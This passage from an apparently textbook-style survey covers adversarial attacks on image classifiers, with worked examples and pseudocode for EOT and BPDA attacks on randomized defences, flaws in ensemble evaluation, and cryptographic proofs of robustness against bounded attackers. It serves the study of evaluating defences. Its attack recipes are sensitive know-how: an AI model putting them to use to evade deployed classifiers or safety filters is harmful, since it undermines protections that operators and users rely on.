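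Two techniques let a white-box attacker deal with defences of this kind. One of them, expectation over transformation (EOT), handles the randomness. The attacker looks for a change to the image that makes noisy copies get the wrong label on average, rather than a change that works on one noisy copy. Suppose the gradient for one pixel comes out as +5, −3, +4, −2, +6 and −1 under six draws of noise. An attacker who relies on a single draw has an even chance of moving the pixel in the wrong direction. The average is +1.5, so an attacker using EOT brightens the pixel. EOT comes from the same work by Athalye and colleagues as the rotation-proof images of the 2018 test. Those images were made by averaging over rotations, whereas an attacker facing Randomized Squeezing has to average over the noise.

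Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets the attacker work around the squeezing defence described earlier, which rounds pixels to the nearest multiple of 10. Because the defence turns 100, 101 and 102 all into 100, a tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real rounding step to get the label but calculates the gradient as though rounding had left the pixel unchanged. This is a useful approximation because rounding never moves a pixel by more than 5. The attacker can therefore keep changing the pixel until it rounds to the next multiple of 10.

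Combined in a targeted attack on Randomized Squeezing, with k draws per step, they look like this:

```
repeat
    for i = 1 to k
        draw fresh noise r
        z ← squeeze(x′ + r)
        gᵢ ← gradient of the loss for target t at z,
             passed back as if squeeze changed nothing
    g ← average of g₁, …, gₖ
    x′ ← Π(x′ − α · sign(g))
```

The minus sign is there because a targeted attack lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen label. With k = 30, a hundred steps take 3,000 runs of the network instead of 100, but this extra computation gives the defender little protection.

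The larger distortion deserves more attention. In the toy classifier that rounds one pixel at 0.50, a natural "3" has its pixel at 0.40, and the noise is δ = 0.1:

| Pixel after the attack | Change | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.51 | 0.11 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who doesn't know about the noise stops at 0.51 and succeeds about half the time. One who averages over the noise continues to 0.60 and always succeeds, at nearly twice the distortion. With a budget of 0.20 or more, the noise gives no protection against this second attacker, but with a budget of 0.15 it helps, because the attacker then succeeds at most 75% of the time. "Defeated at a larger distortion" is therefore a result in EV-CSA only once the budget ε is fixed. Under the paper's definition, a defence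 that forces much larger changes counts as effective, so the same experiment could be reported as either a defeat or a success for the defence.

Sharad and colleagues reasonably saw the result as a defeat. In 2018 they had recommended the defence for access control, such as face recognition on phones. In 2020 they concluded that randomization in its present form can help against black-box and gray-box attackers but can't deter a white-box one. They also changed the paper's title from the name of the defence to a question about the security of randomized defences in general.

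### Why noise and accuracy pull against each other

A result on three defences leaves open whether a better kind of randomness would work. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, gave a general reason for doubt. Let F be a network and t_θ a random change to its input, where θ stands for the random values. The network is invariant if

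F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every input x

A defender wants legitimate images to keep their labels despite the random changes, so they usually train the network on randomly changed images. But the better the network learns to ignore the changes, the more it behaves as if there were no defence.

Their example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around its class, and the undefended classifier answers with the sign of that number. The defence adds a random θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. With σ = 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, the figures work out as follows:

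| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Share that stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence: sign of x | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added: sign of x + θ | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained for the noise: sign of x + θ − 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The second row comes from the normal distribution. With noise, inputs of class +1 have mean 2 and variance 2, so the classifier labels them correctly with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921. Inputs of class −1 have mean 0, so it labels them correctly half the time, and its average accuracy is 71.1%. Under attack the means move to 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the two probabilities to 0.856 and 0.362 and the average accuracy to 60.9%.

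The last column shows that robustness rises when the defence is added, then returns to its starting value as the defender recovers the lost accuracy. The column for accuracy under attack is stronger evidence against the defence, because noise never raises it. The defence looks robust only because it already misclassifies many of the inputs that the attacker would otherwise have flipped. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of existing defences to errors that the randomness itself introduces.

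The argument has a gap because strict invariance covers every input, including adversarial ones, while a defender would accept a network that ignores noise on natural images and reacts to it on altered ones. The example doesn't allow for this, since its noise affects both in the same way. Randomized Squeezing gives mixed evidence. On MNIST with 1-bit squeezing, noise barely changes accuracy on legitimate images and doesn't help under attack, as the argument predicts. On CIFAR-10 with non-local means, noise lowers accuracy by only 0.28 points on legitimate images and raises it by 7.58 points under attack. But the attackers in this gray-box test never optimised against the noise, so the result is weak evidence on whether the gap is real.

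Gao and colleagues also took randomized defences that researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them without it. Ordinary attacks already did well with more, smaller steps. EOT helped only when a defence was sufficiently random, and most were not. When a defence is complex, its weakness can take years to find. BaRT, a 2019 defence that uses 25 kinds of transformation with random settings, was not broken for three years, until Sitawarin and colleagues built an attack tailored to it. Gao and colleagues found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attackers, except for randomized smoothing as a way to certify a decision. They see more promise in choosing randomly between independent sub-problems, such as different frequency ranges in speech, where fooling one does not help to fool another.

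### When averaging misleads the evaluator

Mixtures of networks seemed closer to that ideal. Pinot and colleagues had tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10 with an attack adapted to the mixture, and reported a clear gain in accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* traces the gain to a flaw in that attack, which followed the gradient of the average loss, as EOT recommends.

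Suppose a defence picks one of two networks with equal probability to classify a two-pixel image. The first network fails if pixel 1 rises by more than 7 levels, and the second fails if pixel 2 does. The attacker's total change to the image can be at most 8 levels in L2 norm. Raising pixel 1 by 8 levels fools the first network, so that attack succeeds half the time. The average gradient weights both pixels equally, so an attack that follows it raises each by 8/√2 ≈ 5.7 levels and fools neither network. An evaluator who used this second attack would report a success rate of zero, when the true figure is at least 50%.

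The gradients can also cancel. If the first network fails when a pixel gets brighter and the second when the same pixel gets darker, the average gradient may be exactly zero, and the attack never changes the starting image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that, for linear classifiers, the averaging attack amounts to an attack on an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the mixture, so it can miss an adversarial sample that exists. Training methods that make the networks' gradients less alike worsen the problem, so a defender can raise the measured robustness without making the mixture more robust.

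The paper's attack, ARC, considers the networks in order of their probability and tracks the mixture's expected accuracy, which is what an evaluator wants to lower. For linear classifiers, if every classifier labels the original correctly, ARC provably finds an adversarial sample whenever one exists, though not necessarily the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, across five network architectures, ARC pushed the mixture's accuracy below that of a single network with ordinary adversarial training, erasing an apparent gain of around 15 points.

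EV-CSA is scored on labels, and the average loss is a proxy for them. This proxy works well when the noise is smooth but badly when the classifier switches between a few distinct networks.

### Noise against attackers who only send queries

Randomness has worked better against attackers who cannot see inside the network and must search by sending queries. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the values inside the network instead of to the image. This makes the scores noisy, so an attacker who compares them before and after a small change to the image sometimes keeps a bad change or discards a good one.

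Suppose a change lowers the correct label's true lead by 0.02, and the noise in each reported lead has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two queries then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071, and the attacker sees the wrong sign with probability Φ(−0.02/0.071), or about 39%. Sending each image 25 times and averaging the reported leads reduces that probability to about 8%. Noise of this sort therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs, and whether it prevents the attack depends on the query limit Q.

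Nguyen and colleagues' main theorem links the chance of a wrong decision to the ratio of the variance of the defender's noise to the variance of the attacker's changes, multiplied by a factor that depends on the layer where the noise enters. The effect levels off as the ratio grows. For VGG19, an image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely with the choice of layer. Under Square, a random-search attack that alters square patches of the image, it was 28.9% with noise in block 1, 71.7% in block 8 and 53.8% in block 15.

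The analysis assumes that the noisy scores average out to the original network's scores. If so, every adversarial sample for the original network is still adversarial for the defended network, and the defence only makes such samples harder to find. An attacker who obtains the weights, or a good substitute, avoids that difficulty.

Nguyen and colleagues also use a different success condition from EV-CSA, and their verbal and formal versions of it can disagree. In words, an attack succeeds if it fools the classifier in the majority of calls, but in the formula it succeeds if a wrong label has the highest average score. Suppose there are two labels, and the correct one scores 0.55 in 60% of calls and 0.05 in the other 40%. The classifier is right in most calls, so the attack fails under the verbal condition. But the correct label's average score is 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35, so the attack succeeds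 under the formula. EV-CSA would evaluate the same sample with one fresh call, giving the attack a 40% chance of success, so results under these three rules are not interchangeable.

### A checklist for a claimed result

The right-hand column applies each question to the gray-box tests of Randomized Squeezing.

| What to check | What to ask | Gray-box tests of Randomized Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
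| Attacker | Did it know the defence, and did it optimise against the defence's own randomness? | It knew the network but not the defence, and prepared its samples in advance |
| Objective | Did the attack optimise what the evaluator scored? | No, it optimised against an undefended, deterministic network |
| Target rule | Who picked the target, and does another wrong label count as success? | Next or least likely class, but any wrong label counts against the classifier |
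| N | How many samples, and who selected them? | 100 per attack; for the advantage, the attacker's best 25 or 50 |
| Budget | Is there one distance and one limit for all classifiers compared? | Several distances, with no common limit in the results |
| Repetitions | How many runs with fresh noise, and on how many different images? | 200 runs, on the same 100 samples per attack |
| Retries | May the attacker submit a failed sample again? | No |
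| Legitimate inputs | How much accuracy does the defence cost, measured on the same images? | A loss in every row, but on ImageNet apparently from different image sets |

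## Proving robustness against attackers with limited computing power

Measuring an attack's success rate does not rule out a better attack, and a certificate usually covers only a small radius around each input. A reduction like those used for signatures could show that no efficient attacker wins, provided that some well-studied problem is hard. The reduction would run a winning attacker as a subroutine and use its output to solve the hard problem, for instance to forge a signature.

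Unlike a certificate, a proof of this kind allows adversarial samples to exist, as long as nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

### Computational adversarial risk

In the game that Garg and colleagues defined in 2019, a challenger runs the experiment and the attacker gets one attempt:

1. The challenger draws training examples at random and trains a classifier C.
2. The challenger draws a fresh input x with correct label y and shows both to the attacker.
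3. The attacker may query C and draw more examples. It then outputs x′.
4. If x′ differs from x, the attacker wins if it changed at most ε bits and C gives x′ a wrong label without rejecting it as tampered. If x′ = x, the attacker wins if C(x) ≠ y.

In EV-CSA terms, this is a single submission (N = 1) whose starting sample the experimenter picks at random. An unaltered input can win, but the attacker can't search for one, so it wins this way only as often as C errs without an attack. Letting unaltered inputs win keeps a classifier's risk under attack from falling below its ordinary error. Suppose a classifier rejects 10% of natural inputs and never gives a wrong label. Its ordinary error is 10%, because rejecting a natural input is an error. If only altered inputs could win, its risk under attack would be zero.

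Garg and colleagues define adversarial risk as the highest probability of winning that any attacker in some class can reach. For attackers with limited computing power, this is

AdvRisk(ε, s) = max Pr[attacker wins], over attackers of size at most s that change at most ε bits

The size of an attacker is the number of logic gates in the circuit that carries out the attack. With no limit on s, this is the robust risk defined earlier, apart from the option to reject. A classifier has computational risk at most R if, for every polynomial s(n),

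AdvRisk(ε, s(n)) ≤ R + a negligible amount

Here n sets the length of the inputs and takes the place of the security parameter κ. If training is efficient and a program can generate examples efficiently, anyone can run the whole game. An attacker who disputes a claimed R can then refute it by playing the game and winning too often for the claim to hold.

### Adversarial samples that nobody can find

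Garg and colleagues start with any classifier C₀ that has a small ordinary error α but is vulnerable to changes of a few bits. They build a new task from it by attaching a signature to every input.

With a single key pair for all inputs, this would not work as a learning task. A learner is supposed to need only examples, and the examples would not contain the public key. Nobody without the secret key could generate new examples either. The construction therefore makes a new key pair for each input:

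1. Draw an example (x, y) from the original task.
2. Generate a key pair and use the secret key to compute a signature σ on x.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that a reader can recover the key even after someone has changed a fixed share of the bits.
4. Output (x, σ, encoded key) as the new input, with label y.

The new classifier C decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, C returns C₀(x). Otherwise it rejects the input.

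Without the code in step 3, an attacker could generate its own key pair, sign an altered x with it and swap in its own public key. Suppose that changing 5 bits of x is enough to fool C₀, the signature has 300 bits, and the code corrects up to 1,000 errors in the encoded key. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 bits then has these options:

| What the attacker changes | Bits changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
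| x only | 5 | C rejects the input, because the old signature doesn't fit |
| The signature only | up to 300 | C rejects the input or returns the same label as before |
| x and the signature | up to 305 | a wrong label, if the attacker can forge a signature |
| x, the signature and the key | more than 1,000 | a wrong label, but over budget |

An adversarial sample exists within 305 bits of x, and an attacker with unlimited time can find one by trying all 2³⁰⁰ possible signatures. An efficient attacker can't find one even with a budget of 1,000.

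The reduction makes this precise. A forger who is playing the signature game receives a public key. It draws an example (x, y), asks for a signature on x, encodes the key and passes the resulting input to the evasion attacker, which can't tell it from any other input. Suppose the attacker returns a winning answer. The key in it still decodes to the forger's key, because the attacker stayed within the budget, and the signature is valid, because C did not reject. If the x part is unchanged, C₀ must have been wrong about x already, which happens with probability α. If the x part is new, the forger now holds a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. So

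Pr[attacker wins] ≤ α + Pr[forgery]

If the ordinary error is 5%, an attacker that wins 30% of the time could be turned into a forger that succeeds at least 25% of the time. The forger needs only one signature per key, so a signature scheme that is secure for a single use is enough.

Some classifiers can't reject inputs; a car, for example, has to react to a traffic sign even if it looks suspicious. For this case, Garg and colleagues give a different construction with two labels. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded key and n slots. For label 1, every slot holds the same valid signature on the message, and for label 0, every slot holds the same invalid string. The classifier outputs 1 if it finds a valid signature in any slot. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker must invalidate the signatures in all n slots, which exceeds the attack budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs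 only one valid signature, which a computationally unlimited attacker can find but an efficient one can't. The computational risk is therefore negligible, while the risk against unlimited attackers is ½.

### What the construction assumes

Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. The construction also needs short signatures, whose length grows like a power of log n, so that an attacker with unlimited computing power can replace one with a small change to the input. Short signatures require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. At n = 1,000,000, for example, (log₂ n)² is about 400 bits, which is still far too many to guess.

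The task is artificial. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might call it ad hoc, but reply that before their work there was no provable evidence that computational hardness could help robustness. A less obvious weakness is that the protection depends entirely on the budget. Each input carries its own key, so a valid signature doesn't show who made the input. An attacker who ignores the budget can sign any altered x with a new key, and C will accept it. A real attacker who submits a file to a filter has no reason to leave the key bits unchanged. In the two-label version, the label depends only on whether the signature is valid, so the classifier learns nothing about the message.

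Garg and colleagues also answer a simpler objection, that someone might find a better classifier for the same task that withstands even unlimited attackers. They start from a task, constructed in earlier work, on which every efficient learning algorithm produces a classifier that unlimited attackers can almost always fool. This remains true after they add signatures, but a classifier with low computational risk then exists.

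### Why some hardness assumption is unavoidable

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose efficient attackers win with probability at most α, unlimited attackers win with probability at least β, and β exceeds α by a non-negligible amount. Suppose also that training, drawing examples and measuring distances are all efficient. Then one can efficiently generate puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm solves with more than negligible probability.

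In each puzzle, the solver is given C, x and y and must find an x′ within the budget that C mislabels, which is the same task the attacker faces. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, so a standard translation turns each puzzle into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to adversarial samples. A single puzzle is only moderately hard, so the proof combines many. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, suppose the solver gets 100 puzzles and must solve at least 50. About 80 of the puzzles have solutions, so an unlimited solver nearly always succeeds, while an efficient solver can expect to solve about 20. Garg and colleagues prove a weaker bound for one such bundle and then combine many bundles to make an efficient solver's chance of success negligible.

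If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, then no such puzzles exist and neither does the gap. Proving the gap without any assumption would thus prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem. We don't know whether the gap also yields useful cryptography. A one-way function requires a way to generate a puzzle together with its solution, and here whoever draws x doesn't know the adversarial sample.

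### An efficient attack on a whole class of tasks

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who also worked on the signature construction, had already published a result in 2018 showing that limiting attackers to polynomial time doesn't always prevent evasion. It covers inputs made of n independently drawn blocks, such as n fair coin tosses, where distance is the number of blocks changed. If the classifier has a constant error rate, however small, a polynomial-time attacker can push almost every input into an error by changing on the order of √n blocks. The attacker needs only to query the classifier and the ground truth and to draw more inputs, without seeing the classifier's code.

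The attack goes through the blocks in order. At each one, it estimates the probability that the finished input will be misclassified if the remaining blocks are random, by filling them in at random many times and querying. Then it applies these rules:

- If some value for the block would raise that probability by at least about 1/√n, use it.
- If not, and the block's actual value would lower the probability, replace it with a value that doesn't.
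- Otherwise leave the block alone.

Suppose a classifier takes five random bits and is wrong whenever at least three of them are 1, so its error rate is 50%. The input is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which the classifier gets right, and the threshold in the first rule is 0.2. A 1 in the first position would raise the probability of an error from 0.50 to 0.69, which is less than the threshold requires, but the actual 0 would lower it to 0.31, so the attack changes the bit to 1. The second bit is already 1 and raises the probability to 0.88. Leaving the third bit at 0 would lower it to 0.75, so the attack changes that bit too, and three 1s make the error certain. The attack makes two changes where one would have been enough because it sets each bit without using the later ones.

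The √n comes from how random inputs cluster. Among 10,000 fair coin tosses, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50. If a classifier is wrong only on sequences with at least 5,065 heads, its error rate is about 10%. More than 99% of sequences have at least 4,880 heads, so changing fewer than 200 tosses can move nearly any sequence into the error region. Earlier work had proved that such nearby errors exist for many distributions. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that an efficient attacker can also find them when the input is made of independent blocks.

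Their exact bound on the average number of changes, for an initial error μ and a desired success probability ν, is

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ν)))

With μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.95, an attacker needs to change at most about 77,000 blocks, or 8%, of a 1,000,000-block input. For n = 784, the number of pixels in a scanned digit, the formula gives about 2,150 changes, which is more than the number of pixels, so the theorem places no useful limit on robustness at that size, even if the pixels were independent.

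### How both results can hold

If the blocks of an input are independent, any value of one block is compatible with any values of the others. The blocks of a signed input are not independent, because the signature depends on both x and the key. This dependence defeats the attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which estimates the probability of an error by filling in the remaining bits at random. The signature is then practically never valid, so the classifier rejects nearly every completed input. The estimated probability stays near zero whatever the attacker does to x, so the attacker cannot use the estimates to choose changes.

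The results also define a successful attack differently. The 2018 attack must meet the error-region test, while Garg and colleagues use the corrupted-instance test. This difference probably matters less than the dependence between blocks, since the altered x in a signed input can keep its correct label.

Photographs match neither setting. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so the theorem about independent blocks doesn't apply, but the relation between them isn't a signature that an attacker would have to forge. The 2018 result also doesn't cover other distances, including the L∞ distance that most image tests use.

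### A classifier with a secret key

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) apply a reduction to ordinary image data. Their defence hides random bits inside a classifier and uses them like a key. For each of M small classifiers, the defender splits the classes at random into two groups and trains the classifier to tell the groups apart. One split might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each class then has a codeword, the list of groups it belongs to in the M splits. To label an image, the defender collects the M answers and finds the nearest codeword. The defender returns the corresponding class if fewer than a share r of the answers disagree with that codeword, and otherwise declines to answer.

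With M = 1,000 and r = 0.05, two codewords differ in about 500 places, so to get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker must flip the outputs of roughly 400 small classifiers. The attacker doesn't know which ones because it doesn't know the splits.

Shi and colleagues define a security problem about one small classifier, which is simpler than analysing the whole ensemble. The attacker has an image of class y and a target class t. It knows that y and t are in opposite groups, but not how the other classes were split, and it may not send any queries. It has to find one alteration that flips the answer for nearly every possible split. Shi and colleagues assume that every alteration fails on some share of the splits, and that this share doesn't shrink too fast as the number of classes grows.

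The reduction turns an attacker on the ensemble into one on the single classifier. It trains the other M − 1 classifiers itself, using the public training data, and answers the attacker's queries from those. The attacker then outputs an alteration that fools the ensemble, and this alteration must also flip the single classifier most of the time. Let w be the share of random splits that resist any given alteration. The theorem limits the attacker's probability of success to

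exp(−2M · (w/2 − r)²), if r is below w/2

The ½ appears because two codewords agree in about half of their places, where no flip is needed. With w = 0.3 and M = 1,000, an attacker can expect at least 150 answers that don't fit the target's codeword, but needs fewer than 50 to succeed. The bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or nine times that for an attacker who accepts any of nine wrong labels. The bound rises steeply with r, from 0.7% at r = 0.10 to 82% at r = 0.14. The defender can't make r very small, because r has to exceed the ordinary error of the small classifiers, or the ensemble will decline to answer on too many natural images. Adversarial training usually raises that error, so it combines badly with this defence.

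One step in the proof looks doubtful. The simulation leaves out one vote, and according to the proof, the chance that this vote could change an answer shrinks exponentially with M. That calculation assumes the M answers are independent of the codewords. But if an attacker queries an image on which each small classifier errs with probability 0.05, exactly the threshold, the number of errors in 1,000 answers equals any given value near 50 about 6% of the time. A single vote could therefore decide the result in about 6% of such cases. Such queries might reveal something about individual splits.

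Even if the proof holds, it covers only a black-box attacker who chooses all its queries in advance, so it excludes label-only attacks that search for the decision boundary. Shi and colleagues tested ten rounds of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found good accuracy under attack at low r, but the proof covers only one round. It also doesn't cover an attacker who obtains the code, including the splits.

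The assumption also differs in kind from the one behind signatures, because it concerns how a particular training method behaves on particular images. The only evidence for it is a test in which Shi and colleagues trained 40 random classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tried two standard attacks prepared on an ordinary network. For most pairs of classes, a fair share of the classifiers resisted. When the target was "frog", however, many images were vulnerable, perhaps because the network learns to detect frogs separately whichever group they are in. Testing two attacks can't establish a claim about every possible alteration. The reduction is useful because it moves the uncertainty to a simpler system that is easier to test, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

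### Games between two bounded parties

More recent work limits the computing power of both attacker and defender and drops the distortion budget. In the protocols of Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Alice may send any inputs she likes, but they have to look natural. Bob can try to detect that he is under attack. With e as the error rate allowed on natural inputs, the definitions are roughly these:

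| | What happens | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial defence | Bob publishes a classifier, Alice sends a batch of inputs, and Bob may raise an alarm | Natural batches cause no alarm. On any batch from a bounded Alice, the classifier's error is at most 7e or Bob raises the alarm |
| Transferable attack | Alice sends a batch and Bob labels it | Every bounded Bob has an error above 2e, and none can tell the batch from natural inputs |
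| Watermark | Alice publishes a classifier and a batch, and Bob labels the batch | As for a transferable attack, but someone with Alice's resources can label the batch well |

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen classifier, because a thief who uses the copy makes telltale errors on the secret batch.

The main theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of the three. If learning the task takes a circuit of size S, the weaker party in the defence and the watermark has a size somewhat below √S. Głuch and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that a defender needs about T² operations against an attacker who can perform T, if a defence exists at all. Against an attacker who performs 10⁹ operations, the defender would need about 10¹⁸. The proof treats every circuit of a given size as a possible strategy and uses the equilibrium of the resulting game. There are exponentially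 many circuits, so the theorem doesn't give a practical way of finding the defence.

For tasks of bounded VC dimension, a defence exists even against unlimited attackers. VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of rules by the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In the opposite direction, Głuch and colleagues show that a transferable attack implies two sources of data that differ greatly but can't be told apart by any observer with limited computing power. Cryptographers use such pairs as a building block, so this result, like Garg and colleagues' converse, shows that a strong computational gap implies some form of hardness.

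Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove, in the October 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack or a defence if the stronger party's size is about the square of the weaker one's. The watermark is therefore not needed as a third option. The defence publishes an ordinary classifier and keeps a second procedure for checking inputs. It tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag inputs that this procedure marks as suspicious or inputs on which the procedure and the classifier disagree. Disagreement indicates an error only because each input has one correct label.

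They also give a simple transferable attack based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Each input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In natural inputs the two bits are equal, so a classifier can always be right by reading the visible one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another. No efficient defender can detect the attack or guess the label with probability noticeably above ½. The attacker's inputs don't have to be small changes to natural ones. The same attack works on every efficient defender because none of them can decrypt the bit without the secret key.

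A generative task, in which a question can have many valid answers, can have neither a transferable attack nor a defence that consists of a fixed model when the gap in resources is less than quadratic. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct such a task, in which each valid answer has to carry a long computation further than the question did. The attacker feeds a fixed model its own answers as new questions, in encrypted form, until the model runs out of steps it could have prepared during training. A defender who computes after seeing the question can always add the missing steps. It is not known whether every generative task has either a transferable attack or a fixed-model defence at a quadratic gap. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also cite a result for language models in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

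### What is missing for image classifiers

Proving a trained image network secure in this way would require a procedure that turns any successful attack on it into a solution to a hard problem, and nobody knows of such a problem. In the constructions above, the hardness comes from signatures or encryption added to the data, which ordinary photographs don't contain. Finding an adversarial sample for a standard network is evidently easy, since an attacker who follows the gradient usually succeeds within a few steps.

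The case is less clear for networks trained to resist attacks, because for some images no known attack succeeds and no certificate applies. These images may have adversarial samples that are hard to find, or they may have none and the certificates are too weak to prove it. Garg and colleagues suggest looking for certificates that hold only against efficient attackers, which might cover some of these images. They leave open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification.

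The distortion budget is a further obstacle. In a signed input, the purpose of ε is to stop the attacker from replacing the key. In a photograph, a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 is a convention, and a proof for it would not cover a change of 9 levels or a slight rotation. Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving the set of allowed alterations undefined and using the same set in both of their security problems, so an alteration that really turns a cat into a dog would count as a win in both. Głuch and colleagues instead require inputs to look natural, but testing this requires samples from the natural distribution, and any collection of photographs reflects a choice about which ones to include.
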